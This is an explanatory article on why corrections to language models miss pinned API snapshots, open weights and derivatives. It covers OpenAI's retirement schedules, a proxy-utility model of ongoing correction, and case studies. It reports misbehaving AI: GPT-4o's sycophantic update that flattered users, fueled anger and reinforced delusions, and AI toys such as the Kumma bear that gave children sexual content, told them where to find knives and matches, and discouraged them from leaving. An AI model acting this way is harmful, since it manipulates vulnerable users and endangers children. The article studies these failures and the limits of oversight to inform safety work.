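# Deployed model copies that corrections cannot reach: pinned API snapshots, open weights and derivatives

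## What does it take for a fix to reach a deployed model?

A large language model is a program that generates text from the words it receives, using billions of numbers called weights. The weights are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Developers test a model before release, but some faults appear only once many people use it. For example, a model may flatter its users, or explain how to break into a computer to anyone who phrases the request cleverly enough. The developer then makes a correction, or fix, which is a change meant to remove unwanted behavior found after release.

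By the time a fix is ready, the model usually exists in many copies, and the developer runs only some of them. Businesses have built products on one fixed version and want it to stay as it is. Other people have downloaded the weights or trained new models from them. A correction changes only the copies that the developer still serves and chooses to change. The rest behave as before until somebody else acts. This matters for AI safety because a common argument for releasing models early is that developers can learn from failures in use and repair them.

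### What a deployed copy consists of

A deployed copy of a model is a set of weights in use, plus any software around it. To use the weights, somebody has to load them onto computers, pass text in and return the output, and most services add further software. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes the same distinction between a model and a system. A model is an essential component of an AI system, but it becomes a system only with further components such as a user interface. The ways of putting a model on the market listed in the recital include direct download, physical copy and the application programming interface (API), a connection through which a customer's software sends text to a model on the provider's computers and gets an answer back.

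Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. A snapshot is a dated, unchanging version of a model that a provider hosts, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Customers pin a snapshot by writing its name into their application so that the model they use does not change.

It is easy to pin a model without noticing. For older models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, an undated name such as `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from the 4.6 generation on, an undated name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself the snapshot, and that it is "a common misconception" that such names lead to the latest version. A customer who believes they do will expect fixes that the pinned model never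 receives.

Some copies run with no connection to the provider. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a product that customers host on their own premises with no link to Google's cloud, and Google Cloud offers its Gemini models to those customers. Developers of open-weight models go further by letting anyone download and run the weights.

People also make new models from existing ones. Fine-tuning trains a model's existing weights further on new data, and the original model is called the base model. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so the student can acquire the teacher's behavior without containing any of its weights. Models made in these ways, or by merging several models or compressing one, are called derivatives or descendants.

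### Where a developer can intervene

The most thorough correction is to serve new weights, either by training the model further or by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic always releases updated weights under a new name, so the correction reaches only requests that go to the new snapshot. Requests to an alias go there once the provider updates the alias, which the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said happens "typically within a week" of a release. Customers who use a pinned snapshot have to change the model name in their requests themselves.

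If a customer stays on the old snapshot, the provider can force a change by setting a date to shut it down. In *Deprecations*, its model retirement schedule, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Once the old model is shut down, the customer has to pick a replacement, which need not be the corrected model.

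A much quicker fix is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever runs the model places before the user's text. A line telling a model not to flatter may achieve part of what retraining would. But the line applies only where the model's developer writes the prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that the company periodically updates the prompt in its web, desktop and mobile apps, and that these updates do not apply to the API, where customers write their own. The same weights can therefore behave differently in Anthropic's app and in another company's product.

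Filters sit outside the weights and check what goes into a model or what comes out. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that automated classifiers run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and that they cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message. Filters are the provider's best way to correct a pinned snapshot. Anthropic guarantees that the snapshot's weights won't change, but it lists safety classifiers and the request router among the parts around them that may, so a pinned model is less fixed than its customers might suppose. A filter can stop only what it can recognize. A request for working attack code is fairly easy to recognize, but a classifier would probably struggle with a general tendency to tell people what they want to hear, because that tendency is spread thinly over millions of harmless-looking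 answers.

A provider can also route a flagged request to another model. Anthropic reroutes some cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting similar requests to GPT-5.2. In Anthropic's own apps, this happens by default. On the API, the block applies to every customer, but only those who have opted in and configured rerouting get an answer from the other model. The rest get a stop notice.

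As a last resort, a provider can close a user's account. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider serving a model through an API can authenticate users, limit how much they send and block them at any time. Blocking leaves the model unchanged, so it makes sense against a user who exploits a fault but does not fix the fault for a user it harms.

Apart from new weights, all of these controls belong to whoever runs the computers, so when the weights move to another machine, the controls pass to whoever runs that machine. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think it is worthwhile for developers to publish filters alongside open weights, but they add that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. Developers face much the same problem when a model runs on a customer's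 closed network, even if the weights are not public. Anthropic argued in a US court filing that it has no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon has deployed them and cannot see what they do there, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

In the table below, "yes" means the developer can make the correction without anyone else's help. The table assumes that the developer hosts the alias and the pinned snapshot.

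| Kind of copy | New weights | System prompt | Input and output filters | Routing to another model | Closing an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Yes, by pointing the name to a new snapshot | Only in the developer's own apps | Yes | Yes, though API customers may have to opt in | Yes |
| Pinned snapshot | No, until the customer changes the name | Only in the developer's own apps | Yes | Yes, though API customers may have to opt in | Yes |
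| Copy on a customer's closed network | Only if the customer installs them | Customer decides | Only if the customer installs them | Only to models on the same network | No effect on the running copy |
| Downloaded weights | Only if the user downloads them | User decides | User decides, and can remove them | User decides | No effect on the running copy |
| Fine-tuned descendant | No, someone must fine-tune the corrected base model again | Operator decides | Yes if the developer hosts it, otherwise the operator decides | Yes if the developer hosts it, otherwise the operator decides | Yes if the developer hosts it, otherwise no |
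| Distilled student | No, someone must train the student again | Operator decides | Operator decides | Operator decides | Cuts off further outputs from the teacher, leaves the student running |

The fine-tuned row has two answers because some companies host their customers' fine-tuned models. OpenAI does, and it keeps them running until it retires the base model.

When a developer cannot correct copies of a model, it can only try to withdraw or recall them. Withdrawal stops further distribution, for instance by taking the files off a download page. A recall also seeks to take existing copies out of use. Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to do that with open weights. They note that OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update in April 2025 but could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

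### The argument for correcting a system as it runs

The argument for relying on later corrections is roughly that nobody can write down in advance everything a system's objective should include, but using the system shows the designers what they left out. They revise the objective and the revision takes effect, so a mistake at release does little harm as long as someone is watching. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses this argument mathematically, which makes it easy to see where copies cause trouble.

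In their model, a human (any designer) relies on a robot (any AI agent) to improve the world. The state of the world has $L$ attributes, and the human's utility $U$ rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human can name only $J$ attributes, fewer than $L$, and the robot maximizes a proxy utility that depends only on those.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, utility is 16. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, utility at first rises, peaking at 20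 when all four are at 5. The proxy is still rising at that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this result holds beyond the example. Their first theorem shows that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could trade a little of it for more of a named one and score higher, so the process would not have settled. The second theorem gives the exact condition under which utility can fall without limit. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. When that holds, and a missing attribute can fall low enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility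 below any given level, even with a better optimization algorithm.

Their main remedy is to keep revising the proxy. Time runs in intervals of length $\delta$, and each interval has three steps:

1. The human looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses a new proxy, or OFF.
2. The robot receives the choice.
3. The robot acts on it until the next interval begins.

This alone guarantees very little. A robot could wreck a missing attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, so in the worst case the human does best to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that sacrifices a missing attribute only as far as this improves the named ones. The human names the $J$ attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources used. Close to the current state, any increase in that proxy then also increases true utility. The robot must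 also change the world slowly enough for people to react. If its speed stays below some $\varepsilon$, it travels less than $\varepsilon\delta$ before the next revision, and if that distance keeps it inside the safe region, every round leaves the human better off.

The argument depends on delivery at step 2. The paper's setup has one robot, which receives every message immediately. The paper calls "the preservation of interactivity" key to the solution, but the danger it addresses is a robot that hinders its own correction. A downloaded model can go uncorrected without hindering anyone, because the developer has no way to reach it.

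Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that if the proxy never changes, the game reduces to the original one with a single fixed objective. The pessimistic theorem therefore applies to a copy that no revision reaches, even if the developer keeps revising the proxy. A copy that receives revisions late has, in effect, a longer $\delta$. For a customer who waits until the end of a six-month notice period, $\delta$ is six months, and the guarantee then needs a slower robot or a larger safe region. The paper does not draw this last conclusion, but it follows from the speed condition.

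Only the result's dependence on step 2 carries over to deployed language models. A snapshot with frozen weights does not go on optimizing, so its fault stays the size it was on release day, even if more people come to run into it. The conference meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) listed the paper's applicability to real settings among the reviewers' concerns. Correcting a language model also involves an extra stage, because its objective is applied during training. A revised objective reaches users only as new weights, which somebody then has to install or select.

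Developers state the idea more loosely. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) sets out a principle of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in steps, learning from real use, and giving society time to adapt. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that the post tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In the post, OpenAI expects to use what it learns from the current system to make the next one safe, which can succeed completely while every old copy stays unchanged. The post also calls for ways to intervene in and deactivate AI systems that run on personal devices, but it presents these as something to design.

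The claim that developers can correct failures after deployment therefore means both that they can produce a model without the fault and that people who were using the faulty model end up with the corrected behavior. The spread of model copies makes the second less likely.

### Measuring how far a fix has got

The second claim is a matter of degree, and a simple quantity expresses it. Divide all use of a model into channels, such as the alias, the pinned snapshots and the downloaded copies. Let $w_i$ be channel $i$'s share of all use when the fix comes out, and $p_i(t)$ the part of that channel's use that is on corrected behavior at time $t$. The share of use that the fix has reached is

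$$R(t) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(t)$$

The numbers in this example are invented. By the later date, the provider has shut down the old snapshot, and all of its users have moved to the fixed model, along with a third of the use of downloaded copies.

| Channel | Share of use | Corrected on day one | Corrected at the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 70% | all | all |
| Pinned snapshot | 20% | none | all |
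| Downloaded weights | 10% | none | one third |
| **R(t)** | | **70%** | **about 93%** |

The 93% figure generously assumes that no pinned customers move to another model with the same fault. If a quarter of them do, $R$ reaches only about 88%. But $p_i$ counts corrected behavior regardless of what produced it, so a provider that could put a fully effective filter in front of the old snapshot on day one would start at 90%.

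A single value of $R$ also doesn't show how long the remaining use stays faulty. Suppose the pinned snapshot is shut down after 180 days and nobody moves early. By then, the pinned channel has accumulated as much faulty use as the whole model sees in 36 days, and it adds no more. The downloaded copies accumulate 18 days' worth over the same period. After that, with a third of their use corrected, they add about 24 days' worth every year indefinitely, because they have no shutdown date.

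$R$ also doesn't measure harm. Most people would be glad to lose a fault like flattery, but some users want a model that will help with an attack, and they will look for copies that still do. If we weight the channels by misuse and assume that half of the misuse happens on downloaded copies whose owners don't want to update, the same fix never reaches more than 50% of it.

Finding real numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic. A provider can count requests to its own aliases and snapshots, but there may be no such count for weights that people run locally, since Solaiman and colleagues describe these copies as hard or impossible to monitor. Download figures are a poor substitute because one download can serve a million requests or none.

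## What happens to a pinned snapshot when the provider fixes the behavior?

A pinned snapshot usually doesn't change, so customers keep getting the old behavior until they switch or the provider shuts the snapshot down. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, is a well-documented example, although customers who had pinned it almost certainly avoided its most notorious fault.

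### How a request picks its model

Every API request contains a model name, which the provider's software looks up when the request arrives. If the name is an alias, the provider can change which model an application uses without the customer editing anything.

In a typical case from OpenAI's *Changelog*, on January 13, 2026, OpenAI moved `gpt-realtime-mini`, the alias for a voice model, from an October 2025 snapshot to a December 2025 one. It told customers who needed the October snapshot to request it by its full name. Customers could therefore keep the old behavior, for any reason, for another six months, until OpenAI shut that snapshot down on July 23.

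Some API aliases track the model used in ChatGPT. `chatgpt-4o-latest`, introduced in August 2024, was one of these, and `chat-latest` is a current one. OpenAI released `chat-latest` on May 5, 2026, and had updated it three times by August 6. A fix to ChatGPT's manner should reach this alias before any other model name in the API, but OpenAI recommends a different model for production use.

Many customers have probably never thought about which kind of model name they use. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for people who run websites, notes that most plugins request an undated name such as `gpt-4o-mini`, and that OpenAI's model pages don't state which snapshot that name points to. Many plugins also store the name as a setting in the site's database, where a search of the code won't find it.

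### Why developers pin

Developers pin snapshots because they fit their prompts to a model by trial and error, and a prompt that reliably returns a correctly formatted invoice with one set of weights may fail with the next. Banks, hospitals and other companies in regulated fields also pin because they may have to validate a system again if they change its model. Researchers pin so that other people can repeat their experiments.

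In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Critics argued that the model's behavior had changed rather than its capability, but either kind of change can break an application. Both versions were available as dated snapshots, so a developer who had pinned the March version would have seen no drop.

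The model behind an alias can still change so much that earlier test results no longer describe it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded how OpenAI's models responded over 20 turns. They tested the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest` in August 2025 and again in October, and found "a complete reversal in behavior". OpenAI had updated GPT-5 on October 3 to respond better to people in distress, which may partly explain the change.

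Pinning only postpones this problem. For example, in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify thousands of social media posts about the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the classification with that model through the standard API.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT ran a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI updated every few months. The API offered `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which was meant to follow ChatGPT's version, and three snapshots dated May 13, August 6 and November 20, 2024.

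On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of the model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

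OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, its fastest available fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt alone would probably not have been enough. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the weights and a developer can't simply switch it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports his comment and adds that free users got the old version back first, while paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday,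 April 29.

OpenAI's correction of GPT‑4o's sycophancy in ChatGPT went about as well as a correction after release can. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI restored the older model about five days after the rollout began, and no user had to do anything.

What happened in the API is less certain, because OpenAI's accounts of the episode discuss only ChatGPT. The *Model Release Notes* for March 27 announced that month's version for both ChatGPT and the API model `chatgpt-4o-latest`, but the notes for the April update and its reversal don't mention the API.

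Customers using `chatgpt-4o-latest` probably got the bad update, since The Decoder reported on April 26 that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. If so, they presumably got the rollback too, but not Sunday night's change to ChatGPT's system prompt, because API customers write their own. They would have had the full sycophantic behavior for up to a day or two longer than people using ChatGPT.

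Customers on a dated snapshot almost certainly never received the April update to GPT-4o. In March, OpenAI had planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks", but Wu found that it never released one and that the November 2024 snapshot is still the newest. No dated version of GPT-4o can therefore contain the April update, unless OpenAI altered a snapshot without changing its name. OpenAI has not addressed the question, but this inference from the release dates is fairly safe. $R(t)$, the share of use on corrected behavior, was therefore already 100% for this fault in the pinned channels before OpenAI had a correction to send.

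A similar thing happened a few weeks later with o4-mini, a reasoning model. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version less than a week old because its monitoring had detected more content flags. The dated snapshot in the API was from April 16, so it predated the fault.

Pinned customers also missed improvements. In January 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT with training data up to June 2024, and in March the model became better at following detailed instructions. Pinning also kept any sycophancy a snapshot already had, so the November 2024 weights still have whatever tendency they started with. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April.

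Pinning protects a customer only from faults that later training introduces. If the snapshot already has a fault, the pinned customer keeps it even after the provider has moved everyone else to a corrected version. A developer choosing a snapshot can't know which kind of fault will come up next.

### GPT-4o after ChatGPT

The fault in how GPT-4o handled vulnerable users seems to have persisted. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had at times fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", according to a statement Willison quoted on a software blog.

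In ChatGPT, OpenAI could respond to this by changing which model users got. On August 7, 2025, it made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o and removed GPT-4o altogether, then restored it after users objected. By late September, according to Wu, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. Many users opposed these changes, and Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from people who wanted GPT-4o back or objected to how OpenAI had altered it.

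Kirgis and colleagues found some evidence that the API lacked part of this protection. They ran 14 conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT and 14 with `chatgpt-4o-latest`, starting from the same prompts. Their score for bad behavior, which includes reinforcing delusions and escalating the emotional tone, was nearly twice as high in the API. In ChatGPT, the model referred users to outside help 40 times as often. Kirgis and colleagues assume the weights were the same in both places. If they were, the difference must come from what ChatGPT adds around the model, such as its system prompt or the switching.

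The exact ratios aren't very reliable, since each setting had only 14 conversations and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The additions in ChatGPT also don't always help. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than in the API, though this gap was much smaller.

In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, with no change to the API. It gave two reasons, neither about safety: newer models had the personality and creative features that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Some business customers could keep using it in their own custom chatbots until April 3.

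The versions in the API ended one at a time:

- `chatgpt-4o-latest` was due to close on February 17, 2026, four days after the removal from ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* had reported the plan about three months earlier.
- The May 2024 snapshot was due to end on October 23, 2026.
- The August and November 2024 snapshots will run until January 14, 2027, eleven months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

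During those eleven months, anyone with an API account could build a chat interface for the November 2024 snapshot and offer it to people who missed GPT-4o. Such a service would lack ChatGPT's system prompt and presumably its switching between models. It also would not bring back the version people had grown used to in 2025, which was available only through ChatGPT and `chatgpt-4o-latest`. The versions that lasted longest were older ones without any of the later improvements.

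Outsiders can't easily tell how much old snapshots are still used. When OpenAI scheduled a group of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots for retirement in September 2025, it described their usage as "declining" but gave no figures. The 0.1% figure for GPT-4o use in ChatGPT is a poor guide to the API. ChatGPT users had to deliberately select GPT-4o once GPT-5 was the default, whereas API customers stay on a snapshot by doing nothing, so the share of them on old snapshots is probably higher.

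### How long a snapshot lasts

OpenAI only recently began promising six months' notice before retiring generally available models. Its published retirement schedule had no minimum notice periods in late 2025, but included them by August 2026. Image generators and specialized variants, such as models for chat or coding, get at least three months. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The exception for safety or compliance currently applies to all of these periods.

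The notice period covers only the last part of a snapshot's life. The table gives the full lifespan of some OpenAI models, counted from the date in each model's name and rounded to whole months.

| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0314` (March 2023) | March 26, 2026 | 36 months | 6 months |
| `gpt-4-0613` (June 2023) | October 23, 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
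| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | October 23, 2026 | 29 months | 6 months |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | January 14, 2027 | 26 months | 3 months |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| `gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17` | April 1, 2027 | 12 months | 6 months |

The Brazilian news report *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirms that OpenAI went ahead with the October 23 shutdown of old GPT-4 and o1 versions.

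`gpt-4-0314` was the first dated version of GPT-4. OpenAI released a successor after three months and closed the old snapshot to new users in January 2024, but existing customers could keep using it until March 2026. A customer who never changed the model name kept the original behavior for 33 months after the successor came out.

Lifetimes have become much shorter since then, which limits how long a fault can remain in a pinned snapshot. This limit seems to be a side effect of retirements made for other reasons. When OpenAI announced a large group of retirements in April 2026, it said it aimed to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

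OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, but adds that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using the model afterwards. A customer willing to pay for its own servers at OpenAI could therefore keep using a faulty snapshot after other customers lose access.

Customers who do have to switch can run into new problems with the replacement model. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna. Digital Matters notes that Luna costs less per token but reasons before answering by default, which can slow an application down, raise its total cost and break older plugin code. Customers therefore want time to test, and a provider that quickly shuts down a snapshot to remove one fault may cause several others.

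The same snapshot can also have different shutdown dates at different companies. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and retires them on its own schedule. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was due to end there on March 31, 2026, for standard deployments and on October 1 for several other types. OpenAI's own shutdown date for the snapshot is January 14, 2027. Amazon's Bedrock service has also offered OpenAI models since June 2026. A developer that wants a version out of use has to consider every company that hosts it.

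### Why GPT-4o got three months

OpenAI announced the final GPT-4o shutdown on October 14, 2026, with exactly three months' notice. The rule calls for six months' notice, because GPT-4o is neither a preview nor one of the specialized variants that OpenAI describes. Digital Matters noticed the discrepancy and that OpenAI gave no reason for it.

The safety exception does not explain this well, though the model's history makes it an obvious candidate. OpenAI has not invoked the exception. The same notice covers GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both models, which were not at the center of the controversy. And if OpenAI thought GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep for six months, it would be odd to keep it for three, or to have given the May 2024 snapshot the full six.

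A more likely explanation, though it is a guess from the dates, is that OpenAI is closing a line of business. Customers could fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, and OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning service on January 6, 2027, eight days before these models shut down. Whatever the reason, customers can't rely on the six-month minimum, and a provider can move faster than its own rules allow even without using the safety exception.

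### Fine-tuned models on the provider's servers

OpenAI's fine-tuning customers upload examples, and OpenAI trains a version of one of its snapshots on them and hosts the result without releasing the weights. Because that model is built from one snapshot, it doesn't change when OpenAI releases a better one. A later section covers downloaded models that people fine-tune and run themselves, which have the same problem but no provider in control.

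OpenAI now retires fine-tuned models together with their base, but it has not always done so. When it set a shutdown date of September 13, 2024, for the snapshot `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, it told customers that models they had already fine-tuned from it were not affected. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models to shut down on October 23, 2026. Under the old policy, a retired snapshot's behavior could therefore persist in fine-tuned models on OpenAI's own computers for another two years.

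However, OpenAI is also closing the fine-tuning service that customers would need to retrain their models on a corrected base. It closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. In January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. When the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models shut down a week later, their owners will have no OpenAI model to retrain on, Digital Matters warns.

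Customers could move to a general model with a longer prompt, but some will probably fine-tune an open-weight model instead because it is closest to what they had. OpenAI would then have removed old models from its servers, but it could neither correct nor shut down the open-weight replacements.

### Can the provider change a pinned snapshot?

A provider could also train the fault out of the old snapshot and keep its name. It has the weights, so the only obstacle is its promise not to change them. A silent change would reach every pinned customer at once, including those who don't read the provider's emails. But a provider that makes silent changes could also introduce new faults for customers who pinned the snapshot to avoid bad updates.

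Customers can't easily check that a provider keeps the promise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may modify a model in response to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training), and that outsiders rarely monitor APIs for changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost and infrastructure among the reasons for changing a model, and adds that providers often give no notice.

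OpenAI has made at least one documented fix of this sort, although not for safety. On March 13, 2026, it repaired a small bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images and told customers no action was needed. It announced the change under the undated model name and did not specify whether the dated snapshot changed too. A month earlier, when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers, it stated that the weights were unchanged.

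*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) claims that OpenAI silently changed a pinned GPT-4o snapshot, but the evidence is weak. In the study, an AI agent tried 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step. The snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, compared the answers in pairs, and the agent then used the winning approaches more often. Liu measured how much the preferences the agent learned on text tasks affected what it learned on visual tasks, where 0 means no effect and anything above 0.5 counts as strong. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18, but eight runs in June with the same settings all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference.

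There are other plausible explanations. Liu reached GPT-4o through a third-party proxy, which may have changed something. When Liu repeated the test through another service on June 27, the strong effect returned, at 1.25 over five runs. The agent also picks its approaches partly at random, so it is hard to see how eight separate runs could all come out at exactly zero if GPT-4o was really judging the answers. A connection fault, or replies that the software couldn't read, would explain the zeros better than a new version of the model.

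Better methods for checking exist. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that tracking them can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) available through the gateway OpenRouter return them. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the model's output. It uses inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, so even a tiny change in the weights can noticeably change how often each one appears. It costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods and has been demonstrated on 131 endpoints. Regular checks like this could settle a claim such as Liu's.

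The other way to act faster on a pinned snapshot is to shorten its retirement notice for safety reasons. OpenAI gives no safety reason for any of the retirements it has listed since 2022. The shortest notice on the list is three days, for a group of early coding models in March 2023, and their entry gives no reason at all.

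## What can a developer do about its model inside someone else's product or network?

Unlike customers who pin a snapshot, many people who use a language model don't know which company's model is answering, because they talk to a toy or a help desk that another company built around it. If the developer still runs the weights, it can cut off the product's access to the model, but the company that built the product writes the system prompt and can switch to another developer's model. The developer can't cut off access if the weights run on a network it can't reach.

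### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 plush bear that talks with children. Its maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, ran it on GPT-4o by default, according to Futurism's *Bear Market*.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. They found that the toys' safeguards varied in effectiveness and sometimes broke down entirely. Some toys told testers where a child could find matches or knives. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

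Kumma was the most sexually explicit. When the testers mentioned "kink", it explained the topic and asked about the user's own sexual preferences, according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. In conversations of up to an hour, it explained sex positions. It also told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. The testers had raised the subject of sex, so these results show what Kumma could say but not how often a child would hear it. However, Kumma also introduced sexual ideas they had not mentioned.

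It is debatable whether GPT-4o itself had a fault here, since an adult who asks a chatbot about kinks may well want an answer. Murray and colleagues point out that companies market these toys for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the technology behind adult chatbots, which OpenAI and others don't currently recommend for children. Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* plausibly connects Kumma's eagerness to GPT-4o's sycophancy. But a less sycophantic model would still have needed a system prompt and filters suited to small children, and FoloToy was in the best position to add them.

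### What the suspension changed

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models within about a week of PIRG's November 13, 2025 report. It said FoloToy had broken its rules against using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18 (Veltman, 2025, *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*). FoloToy announced a safety audit and stopped selling all its toys, including a talking panda, rabbits and a cactus that also appeared to run on GPT-4o.

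FoloToy announced only a halt in sales, which is a withdrawal, though AFP called it a recall in its headline. Families kept their bears. Neither company seems to have explained what happened to those bears, and OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension. If the bears reached GPT-4o only through FoloToy's account, the suspension would have cut them all off at once. Each bear would then have stopped answering or switched to another model that FoloToy provided. The suspension would therefore have affected toys already in use, which the halt in sales did not.

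On November 27, two weeks after PIRG's report, AFP found the Kumma bear back on sale at the old price. FoloToy said on its website that the toy now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

Other reports suggested that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. KnowTechie reported that owners could choose GPT-5.1 for their bears in FoloToy's web portal. Neither company confirmed that access had been restored, and neither replied when Futurism asked. AFP's account is better evidence of what Kumma ran on when it returned, because it comes from FoloToy's own description of the product. Both reports may be right, since FoloToy could have used Coze by default and offered GPT-5.1 as an option.

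PIRG retested Kumma in December and found that it no longer explained kinks or taught children to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy said it had improved its content moderation and added cloud-based rules, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. If those rules run on FoloToy's servers, they also protect children who already had a bear. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from the change of model.

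The toymaker corrected the product, while OpenAI only removed its own model from it. The suspension may have pushed FoloToy to act, but so may the bad publicity. FoloToy could instead have connected the bears to another model and changed nothing else, and the bears might then have kept giving children harmful answers without GPT-4o.

$R(t)$ is a flawed measure of how far a fix has spread if a developer counts only its own model's traffic. The developer can raise $R$ by suspending a badly behaved customer, because that customer's use drops out of the sum. $R$ rises even if the customer's users get the same behavior from a competitor's model.

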